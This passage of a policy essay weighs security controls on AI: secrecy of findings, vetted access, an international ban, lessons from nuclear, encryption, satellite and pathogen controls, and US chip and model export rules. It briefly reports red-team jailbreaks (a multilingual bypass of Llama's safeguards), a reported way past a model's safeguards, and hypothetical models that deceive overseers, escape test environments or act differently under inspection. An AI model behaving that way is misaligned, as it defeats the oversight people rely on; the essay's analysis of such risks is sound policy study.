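Keeping the state out wouldn't spread the power widely either. A handful of companies already control the most capable models, and Leahy and Alfour quote the head of one of them calling AI companies a risk to governments. If superintelligence arrived under private ownership, its managers would have the same advantage as a government, with fewer constitutional limits. One safeguard is to divide control, so that a company runs the system, a separate agency can stop it, and a court can review both. Katzke and Futerman also suggest that such a system should refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers are supposed to. Designing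 these safeguards would take time and public debate, both of which a race would limit.

### What secrecy hides

Rules that let officials withhold dangerous findings could also help them hide embarrassing ones. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems for a programme run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They found 139 new ways around the safeguards. For example, Meta's Llama model would explain how to join terrorist groups if someone asked in Russian or Gujarati. The institute never published the report on the exercise, reportedly to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration (The Decoder, *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*). No security rule required the institute to withhold it, and if a law had made such findings secret by default, outsiders might never have learned that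 the report existed.

A better argument for secrecy comes from cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments and private messages. On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Their joint statement, as published by OpenAI, doesn't name the affected systems. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and aren't publishing their methods or the exact timing of the discoveries. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect newer "post-quantum" standards. They also say they will move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

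The companies chose this secrecy themselves, and the government reportedly wanted more. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the National Security Agency (NSA) asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* reports that the agency asked them to limit such work to small teams that coordinate closely with it. The companies appear to be continuing the research. They argue that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

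Secrecy suits this case unusually well because defenders can switch to safer standards without knowing the details, which an attacker could use at once. The details need to stay secret only until defenders have switched, which helps because the weaknesses are in the mathematics and anyone with a good enough model might find them. A thief might find them sooner by stealing the model, and the report of gaps in both companies' security came out in the same week as their statement.

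Secrecy still does harm, because most cryptographers can't check the findings and a hospital has to decide how urgently to spend money on a danger that nobody will describe. The governments have provided some of the missing scrutiny, and the technical director of Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Secrecy from the public is much less harmful when independent experts can see the evidence.

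By contrast, Anthropic published two earlier discoveries in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and another on a weakened version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so experts could study them without endangering anyone. A rule that made every such discovery secret from the moment it was made would have kept both attacks from those experts.

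Secrecy is hardest to justify for findings about loss of control. If a company learns that a training method makes models deceive their overseers, publishing that finding gives criminals very little help and may stop another company from making the same mistake. For findings that fall in between, such as an exact account of how an agent broke out of its test environment, a company could publish the general lesson and share the details with vetted researchers. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Such evaluators could work under security clearances, as long as the government couldn't remove them for reporting bad news.

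### When defenders lose tools

In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks using AI. Hospitals and water treatment plants were among the likely targets, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Such facilities need capable models to find and fix their weaknesses, but many are small and unlikely to be among the first vetted for access.

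Suppose criminals will get a hacking ability from an open-weight model in six months. If a hospital gets vetted access to the same ability after one month, it has five months to repair its systems before the attacks begin. If vetting takes eight months, the hospital gets access two months after the criminals do. The restriction can therefore protect the hospital or expose it, depending on how long vetting takes. OpenAI's plan to start with trusted testers makes sense if those testers include the people who maintain widely used software, because one repair by them can protect thousands of hospitals.

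Restrictions are easier to justify when repairs are slow. A software company can fix a flaw in days, though a power station may take much longer to install the fix. Vaccines against a new pathogen take months to develop and distribute. A model's ability to design pathogens may therefore need to be restricted for years, while a long delay in releasing its hacking ability could leave defenders worse off.

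### A jointly verified ban

Some people who fear loss of control reject both a race and controls that would leave its winner free to build superintelligence. Leahy and Alfour want a worldwide ban on building it. They oppose a US-only ban on new data centres because companies could move abroad, use their existing data centres, or improve their methods. They cite an estimate that the language model GPT-2 may have cost about $43,000 to train originally and that an equivalent now costs about $73.

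They propose agreements that take effect only when enough countries have joined, so that no country has to go first. A country that broke the rules would face export controls, then sanctions or trade embargoes. They say that other countries would have a right to defend themselves if it pursued superintelligence. Browne instead wants Britain to ban superintelligence on its own soil first and then build a coalition. In 2025 he joined more than 800 other prominent people in calling for a ban until scientists agreed that superintelligence could be safe and the public consented.

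A ban works only if countries can check on each other without revealing too much. Inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see military secrets, which is one reason arms control treaties are rare. Katzke and Futerman argue that inspection is easiest when a weapon looks different from civilian technology and isn't in everyday use. AI in general meets neither condition, but they think a superintelligence project would meet both, since it would need the very largest data centres and nobody would yet depend on the result. Satellites could find the sites, and whistleblowers, outside auditors and devices built into the chips could help show what was happening inside.

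Katzke and Futerman's case looks weaker now that companies train frontier models as commercial products. A training run for next year's product may look just like an attempt at superintelligence, and even the company may not know which it will turn out to be. Negotiators would probably have to ban all runs above some size, including many harmless ones. They would also have to lower the limit as methods improved, whereas a licensing scheme meant only for the frontier would raise its threshold every year. Like Belfield, Katzke and Futerman accept that spreading training over many small sites would make limits harder to enforce.

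They expect little need for punishment, because countries that understood the danger would not want to cheat. That seems optimistic, since one government that believed it could control the system would be enough to break the agreement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a halt unless they could detect and stop violations. They hope that threats of sabotage will push governments towards inspections, and that inspections will gradually replace the threats.

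Supporters of a ban and supporters of deterrence therefore want some of the same things, including inspections and a way to stop a country that refuses them. They differ on whether countries should agree on a limit before any of them makes threats. In either case, governments would have to let foreign inspectors into data centres that hold company secrets. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping military AI systems out of the buildings where companies train their largest models.

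## What did security controls achieve and cost in earlier technologies?

Governments have tried most of these controls on other technologies. The controls worked best on nuclear material and worst on encryption and commercial satellites, which buyers could get from other countries. The rules for dangerous pathogens fall in between, and nobody has measured their benefit well.

### Nuclear technology

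After August 1945 it was clear that one bomb could destroy a city and that other countries would want their own. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the US government a monopoly on fissile material and kept the knowledge behind it secret. The 1954 act kept much of the secrecy but let private companies build and run reactors under federal licence. Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025) credits the 1954 framework with letting America lead in both civilian and military uses "safely and securely", and calls for similarly centralised federal rules for AI.

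Secrecy about bomb design delayed other countries by only a few years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project. Britain, whose scientists had worked on the project before the 1946 act shut them out, tested one in 1952. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and within about three years they had a credible design. A country with such a design would still have needed plutonium or enriched uranium, and the reactor or enrichment plant to make it takes years to build and is hard to hide.

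International controls therefore concentrate on nuclear material. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let inspectors account for their uranium and plutonium. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Nine countries have it today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003. South Africa secretly built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991.

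The gap between the 25 nuclear powers Kennedy described as possible and the actual nine overstates what the treaty did, because many countries that could have built a bomb may never have wanted one. Germany and Japan relied on American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their programmes. Trade in civilian technology even helped India get the bomb. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and the main suppliers responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Still, it is hard to believe that the number would be nine if any government could have bought plutonium.

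The best data on cost concern reactor licensing, which aims to prevent accidents and has little to do with bombs. Critics often blame licensing for the price of nuclear power. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined this claim using five decades of American data. Across 107 plants, construction costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled, whereas forecasters usually expect costs to fall by 1 to 10 percent with each doubling. Costs also rose among plants of the same standard design, and the first plant was the cheapest for three of the four designs examined.

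For one common nuclear plant design, indirect costs such as engineering offices and site supervision accounted for 72 percent of the increase in construction costs between 1976 and 1987. A 1988 government database lists many causes, most of which stemmed from safety rules. When rules changed during construction, engineers had to redesign the plants and workers had to redo work they had already done.

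To estimate how much was due to regulation, Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in after an accident. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30 percent of the rise to safety staff and procedures interfering with work on site, about 30 percent to research and redesign, and most of the rest to other declines in productivity. Workers on nuclear sites were unproductive for three-quarters of their scheduled hours, mainly because managers hadn't arranged for tools, materials or enough space.

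Regulation probably caused more than 30 percent of that building's cost increase, because some of the redesign was also for safety. For example, a new cooling system that relies less on human operators needed a steel shell five times as thick. But the building made up only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's cost in the 1970s and 1980s, so the 30 percent figure can't be applied to whole plants. Some other countries also license reactors but had better results. Costs fell in France when one firm built the same model repeatedly, and stayed stable in Japan from 1980 to 2011. This suggests that changing the rules during construction raises costs more than strict rules alone.

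Coal plants kill people through air pollution even in normal operation. A safety rule may therefore cause more deaths than it prevents if it makes reactors so expensive that a utility builds a coal plant instead. Like Peltzman's patients who die waiting for a drug, the victims of this pollution seldom know what harmed them. It is uncertain how many of these deaths to blame on regulation, because public fear after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, poor management and later cheap natural gas also kept utilities from building reactors.

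### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American intelligence agencies relied on reading foreign messages, and officials feared that good encryption would hide the plans of armies, terrorists and drug smugglers. Until the end of 1996 the State Department treated encryption software as a munition, so anyone sending it abroad needed an arms-export licence. The Commerce Department then took over civilian products but still required licences. Putting an encryption program on the internet counted as exporting it, unless the author took steps to keep foreigners from downloading it.

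Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he could publish it. The department told him that he needed a licence for the program, a plain-English version of it, and the academic paper describing the method. It dropped the requirement for the paper only after he sued. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a divided Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled in his favour. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They faced no deadline once an application reached the president, and no court could review the result. The judges held that this licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning that the state was blocking speech in advance. The court later vacated the decision (Politech, 2000), so it set no binding precedent.

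Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. Officials told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence but might need one to export it in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, the form of a program that people write and read, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court added that national security can outweigh this protection, but that the government would have to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule would reduce them. It sent the case back to the lower court because the export rules had just changed.

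An AI licence justified only by forecasts of extinction could fail that test. But a court might decide that the test doesn't apply, because people can read source code but not a model's weights.

In January 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed companies to sell encryption of any strength to private customers in nearly any country. Most sales first required a technical review, but companies could go ahead after 30 days if officials raised no objection. People who published free source code only had to send officials a copy or a link. Companies still needed a licence to sell some products to foreign governments, and sales to seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, remained banned. Officials had already made exceptions for banks, medical users and online merchants because their businesses needed encryption.

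By then, foreign customers had plenty of other suppliers. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) surveyed the market outside the United States. It covered 805 products from 35 countries, according to *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016). The count doesn't show that the foreign products were as good or as widely used as American ones, but a terrorist needed only one good program to hide messages.

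It is hard to say what export controls on encryption achieved, because intelligence agencies don't publish what they manage to read. The controls may have kept strong encryption out of mass-market software for several years, since American companies dominated that market. They also created a security weakness that lasted much longer than the rules. In 2015 researchers discovered that many websites still accepted the deliberately weak keys designed for export in the 1990s, and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using them, which left users vulnerable in the United States as well as abroad.

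### Commercial satellites

In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying Intelsat 708, an American-built satellite, failed at launch. An insurance broker wanted an explanation before it would cover more launches, so engineers from American companies joined the inquiry, without any US officials taking part. Rockets that launch satellites have a lot in common with ballistic missiles. The US government heavily fined Loral and Hughes for allegedly helping China diagnose this failure and an earlier one. *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, 2020) points out that the violations mainly concerned the rockets, but that several members of Congress blamed looser export rules for satellites.

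Congress moved commercial satellites and their parts from the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods to the State Department's munitions list, effective March 1999. It also took away the president's power to move them back, a power he kept for every other dual-use product.

Thirteen years later, the Departments of Defense and State concluded in their *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) that keeping widely available satellites on the munitions list provided "no noticeable benefit to national security", because other countries sold equivalents with fewer restrictions. Neither department exists to promote exports, so their view carries more weight than the industry's complaints. They still wanted some controls, because even a basic satellite could give an inexperienced country its first military communications or a way to jam an enemy's signals.

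Some of the monitoring also missed the danger that had prompted it. An American company that launched a satellite from Russia had to pay for guards for the custom table that had held the satellite, even after the satellite was on the rocket. But the law didn't require anyone to monitor American and Russian engineers discussing how to modify a Russian rocket engine.

The size of the economic damage is disputed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) says that the American share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63 percent in 1996–1998 to 41 percent in 2002–2005. An earlier survey estimated that lost foreign sales averaged $588 million a year from 2003 to 2006. Exporters estimated total losses of $988 million to $2 billion for 2009 to 2012, or roughly $250 million to $500 million a year. Some foreign firms advertised satellites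 as "ITAR-free", after the initials of the American arms-export rules. One large American company turned down a Canadian order for magnets because it couldn't tell whether the rules covered them.

Hoffner argues that the market-share figures are much weaker evidence than people think. Analysts record a satellite's revenue in the year it launches, often at least three years after it was ordered, so most of the satellites behind the 63 percent figure were ordered in the early 1990s, when the United States also controlled satellites as munitions. The fall after 1999 coincided with the dot-com crash, which bankrupted satellite companies such as Iridium and Globalstar. By 2013 the American share had reached 69 percent, its highest level yet, although satellites were still on the munitions list. The best-selling "ITAR-free" satellite turned out to contain American parts whose makers had failed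 to get licences. The Space Review reports a steeper fall, from 83 to 50 percent, but also cautions that export rules weren't the only cause.

Hoffner is probably right about market share, but the recovery doesn't show that the controls were harmless because, as he acknowledges, the share might have been even higher without them. The lost-sales surveys are better evidence because they cover particular deals, although companies had a reason to exaggerate. Hoffner puts the losses from 2003 to 2006 at about 1 percent of the American space industry's revenue but 17 percent of its foreign sales. That was a serious loss for exporters, but much smaller than the collapse some of them described.

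Congress later restored the president's power, and in May 2014 officials published rules returning most commercial satellites to the Commerce Department's list (SatNews, *Satellite Export Controls Now Fundamentally Changed*, 2014). The ban on sales to China stayed in place. A narrower rule in 1999, aimed at sales to China and at technical help with rockets, might have dealt with most of the original danger without affecting a magnet order from Canada. Correcting the mistake took 15 years, partly because Congress had written it into law.

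### Dangerous pathogens

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria on a fake laboratory letterhead. The supplier sent them but later grew suspicious and alerted the authorities. Police found the vials unopened in his car. Harris pleaded guilty to wire fraud because no law prohibited private citizens from owning plague, according to *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015). Morse works at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and co-chaired the committee that designed the subsequent rules.

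Those rules created a list of "select agents", germs and toxins that could do severe harm. From 1997 laboratories had to register with the CDC before sending or receiving one, but not if they only kept one. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores, which infected 22 people and killed five. The FBI asked the CDC which laboratories had the strain, and the list it got was probably incomplete. Congress has since required laboratories to register the agents they hold, and everyone with access to pass a federal security check. Anyone who possesses such an agent without a peaceful reason can go to prison for up to ten years. Laboratories holding the most dangerous agents need at least three security barriers. Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes, or the barriers must hold intruders until they do, according to *Trimming tiers*.

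The security record looks good. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories filed 727 reports of lost or released agents and none of theft. They made 3,412 transfers in that time, and the only confirmed loss was a shipment that the FBI believes was destroyed at a courier's facility. But nobody kept comparable records before the rules, so it is unclear how many thefts the rules prevented. The anthrax spores mailed in 2001 seem to have come from a federal laboratory, and rules that keep outsiders away do little to stop an insider. Officials later added continuing assessments of staff who work with the most dangerous agents. Some listed germs also occur in nature, where a trained person could collect them, so the rules are more useful for smallpox, which no longer circulates.

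The usual evidence on cost is a study by Dias and colleagues (2010), which Morse summarises. They counted the papers published per million dollars of funding before and after 2002. For comparison, they did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that isn't on the list.

| Subject | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 82% |
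| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 57% |
| *Klebsiella* (not on the list) | 26 | 17 | 35% |

Research became more expensive even where the rules didn't apply. *Klebsiella* research fell from 26 papers per million dollars to 17. If anthrax research had followed the same trend, it would have fallen from 17 papers per million dollars to about 11. It fell to 3, so each paper cost about 3.7 times as much as the trend would predict. Ebola research would have produced about 9 papers per million dollars but produced 6, so each paper cost only about 1.5 times as much as the trend would predict. Anthrax and Ebola were subject to the same law, so a difference this large suggests that something besides the law affected the cost.

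One likely cause is the increase in funding after the attacks. Federal spending on biodefence research through the main infectious-disease institute rose from $200 million in 2001 to an average of about $1.6 billion a year, according to the Combating Terrorism Center. When funding grows eightfold, some of the money goes on new buildings and less promising projects, so papers per dollar would probably fall even without new rules. *Klebsiella* research had no such boom, so the comparison with it can't correct for this effect. Morse adds that animal experiments in high-security laboratories are expensive, and that universities were charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants.

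Other signs suggest the rules slowed research without severely damaging it. The total number of papers on anthrax and Ebola rose after 2002, more institutions took part, and new scientists entered the field, though many soon left. International collaboration on anthrax declined. In surveys in 2004 and 2005, about 40 percent of researchers who worked with listed agents said they had spent research money on security upgrades. Yet in a later survey, 93.4 percent of investigators agreed that the agents should be regulated, whereas exporters never supported the satellite rules that widely.

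The list has a newer weakness because laboratories can now make genetic material to order. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* points out that the American rules cover only whole genomes, which leaves out shorter dangerous sequences. A list of things people may not possess becomes less useful as those things become easier to make from information.

### What separates the cases

| | Nuclear material | Encryption | Commercial satellites | Pathogens |
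|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical bottleneck | Enriched uranium or plutonium | None | Specialised factories, but in several countries | Strong for smallpox, weak for germs found in nature |
| Foreign alternatives | Few, and most suppliers cooperate | Hundreds of products | Equivalent satellites, mostly with fewer restrictions | Foreign laboratories and natural sources |
| List of what is controlled | Clear for the material | Confusing, since print and electronic copies differed | Far too broad | Clear, with 65 agents and toxins by 2015 |
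| Civilian demand | A few kinds of user | Soon almost everyone online | Broadcasters, phone companies and others | Mostly researchers |

Foreign alternatives seem to matter most. They limited what the controls on encryption and satellites could achieve, and foreign firms gained the sales that American firms lost. William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls as an under secretary of commerce, calls this a familiar pattern. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he lists satellites, encryption, night-vision equipment and high-performance computers among the products where strict controls pushed buyers towards other suppliers. He also warns that unrestricted exports eventually reach hostile countries. He considers neither approach clearly better, but sees a need to innovate faster than rivals.

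Large civilian demand for a controlled technology gives foreign companies a reason to offer alternatives. It also creates political pressure for exceptions, as it did when banks and shops needed encryption. Plutonium has few buyers, so few companies lobby against strict rules for it. This suggests that controls on the largest AI training runs would last longer than controls on models that millions of people already use.

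A precise list helps only if officials can change it. Officials review the pathogen list at least every two years, and after scientists complained that all agents faced the same rules, they eventually reserved the strictest rules for 13 of them. Congress, by contrast, made satellites much harder to reclassify, and the controls on them stayed strict long after foreign firms had caught up. A compute threshold for AI would need changing every year, so writing it into law could likewise keep it in force after it is out of date.

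Four cases can't establish general rules, and hindsight makes the pattern look clearer than it was at the time. In 1963, few people could have known that the nuclear controls would hold so well. Historians remember the encryption and satellite controls partly because they caused public disputes, while a control that stopped a terrorist would leave little trace. The stakes also differ. When the encryption rules failed, intelligence agencies lost access to some messages, but a single failure to contain an AI system might be irreversible.

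None of these controls dealt with a technology that people believed could act on its own, so the export limits on satellites and encryption offer almost no guidance on loss of control. Reactor licensing and laboratory safety rules are more relevant, because they restrict people who already have something dangerous and are trying to use it responsibly. They require containment buildings, sealed laboratories and on-site inspectors, and a similar approach might help with AI, although an AI system, unlike a reactor, might behave differently when an inspector is watching.

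## What happened when the United States applied export controls to AI?

The United States has used export licensing more than any other security control on AI. It has restricted sales of AI chips to China since 2022, and for 18 days in June 2026 it required a licence before foreigners could use two of Anthropic's models. Officials cited foreign militaries, rival developers and cyberattacks. They didn't cite human extinction, so both episodes provide useful evidence about how export controls work but hardly any about whether extinction risk would justify them.

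### Four years of chip rules

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office in charge of most export licences, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. It tightened the rules a year later. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* gives China's military modernisation as the reason.

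In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration went much further with the diffusion rule. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the rule created a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and, for the first time, for model weights. The control on weights applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and officials would normally have refused licences outside a short list of allied countries. The National Law Review adds that the rule also covered weights trained abroad in data centres that relied on American chips.

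In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the diffusion rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation", but it left the text in the regulations for another 18 months. Nobody ever had to comply with the rule, so the most ambitious American attempt to control model weights produced no evidence about the effects of such controls.

The US government cited national security both when it restricted sales of AI chips to China and when it later allowed them. In April 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told Nvidia in a private letter that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip there, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge. By July officials had reversed that decision. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also eased the rule for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, replacing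 a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Exporters had to meet nine conditions, including a cap tied to their American shipments. BIS called the change necessary for "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI.

Critics thought the easing could erase most of the American advantage. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The H200 was better than any Chinese chip, but Beijing discouraged its companies from buying it because it wanted them to buy Chinese chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Nvidia's share of China's AI processor market fell to zero.

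Chinese companies could still rent American chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that such remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). American officials also suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company that serves Chinese customers, of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

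Since November 19, 2026, a rule on remote access has required exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The same applies to companies from about 20 other countries, including Russia and Iran. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Most shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand also need a licence, because BIS considers chips sent there more likely than usual to be diverted. Data centres already over the limit have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence.

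The limit is low, since 750 H100s would take about two years to perform 10^26 operations even at their theoretical top speed. The rule also adds up the chips in linked data centres, so a customer can't avoid it by renting 700 chips in each of ten buildings. Exporters must find out who a data centre's customers are, and The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that BIS will treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. But the rule doesn't cover systems that only recommend products or content, and a dishonest customer might claim to be running one.

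The government was divided over the November rule. BIS described the rule as written "at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused the Commerce Department of acting too late on Megaspeed, and Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). An export control on a rival also gives the government leverage in trade talks, so officials may loosen or delay it for reasons unrelated to the danger.

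### How far behind is China?

Chinese companies have much less computing power than American ones. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates from satellite images and other evidence that it has the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that this is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. China has enough electricity but not enough chips, and Nvidia's newest ones do about 2.5 times as much work for the same power.

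The shortage will probably last because Chinese factories can't yet make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026. But it expects Nvidia to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte as Huawei does by then, up from nearly three times. Together, these forecasts imply that Huawei would produce only about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028.

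The chip controls limit how many large training runs and experiments Chinese developers can do, but don't stop China from training large models. At theoretical top speed, Horinger could perform 10^26 operations in about a week, and Colossus 2 could do so in about half a day. Real training runs are slower, but Horinger could still produce a model above the diffusion rule's threshold.

The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in computing power. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models from both countries. In May 2026 it judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier. In July it found GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, comparable to an American model released about six months earlier. Both Chinese models have open weights. Two tests of different companies' models can't show whether the gap is shrinking.

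The gap is wider in hacking. On July 23, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published a joint test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises the results.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Best closed American models |
|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws exploited to the most serious level | 0 of 41 | About 20 of 41 |
| Average progress in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
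| Complete attacks on that network | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 |

The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers wouldn't get the results in the last column. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. Even one success in ten is worrying in a model that anyone can download, since a criminal can keep trying.

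In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) call the chip controls a failure because the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed while the controls were in force. They suspect that the controls sped this up by pushing China to build cheaper models and its own chips. Huawei has certainly gained. It expects $12 billion in revenue from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, and DeepSeek designed its V4 model to run well on Huawei's chips.

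But the gap might have narrowed even faster if Chinese developers had been able to buy as many Nvidia chips as they wanted. Nobody can test this directly, because there is no second China without controls. The controls do seem to have limited China's computing power, since Huawei can't come close to replacing the chips Nvidia would have sold. However, the evidence on models suggests that a large advantage in computing power gives a lead of months rather than years.

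### Copying from answers

Chinese developers can make up for some of the missing computing power by distillation, which means sending a stronger model a huge number of questions and training their own model to give similar answers. Anthropic has often warned that DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories do this with its models.

The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States uses about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, which should give it a lead of about 13 months. Distillation lets Chinese companies close roughly half of that gap, leaving about six and a half months, according to Heffernan (2026) in *United States vs China*. CAISI measured a similar lead, but the agreement may partly be luck, because nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much of their progress came from distillation.

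Factors other than distillation could also explain the Chinese companies' progress. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from sale to China. If he is right, they have more computing power than the rules allow, and distillation explains less of their progress. Moonshot had earlier been accused of copying and of using restricted chips abroad, accusations that China's embassy called entirely unfounded.

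Distillation weakens chip controls because a company that sells a model's answers can't keep every rival from training on them. Developers can watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts, but a determined rival can open new ones. But a developer that relies on distillation has to wait for someone else to build a better model first, so the technique is much more useful for following closely than for taking the lead.

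### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released two models on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States.

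Within hours, Anthropic had shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality. Blocking foreign internet addresses wouldn't have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. Anthropic needed a licence to serve a Canadian visiting San Francisco as well as one in Toronto. The R Street Institute adds that customers can disguise their location, and that the order didn't stop Americans from passing the model's answers to foreigners.

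The government may have wanted this result. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials were trying to block Fable for everyone and knew that Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing it. An official quoted by Axios said they had first asked the company to pause the release, without success. Export law let them act within a day because BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and in private, with no public comment beforehand.

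On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 without a licence. It also exempted the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fable remained unavailable. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had added a filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models and faster warnings about ways around their safeguards. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement, according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine.

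The order showed that a government can remove a hosted model from the market in one evening, which would be impossible with an open-weight model. But it restricted only exports and use by foreign nationals. Anthropic's American staff in the United States could lawfully have kept using the models inside the company, and the order didn't stop the company from training a stronger one. A similar order wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face the following month.

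### How serious was the danger?

Both sides agree that researchers had reported a way past Fable's safeguards. They disagree about what it let people do.

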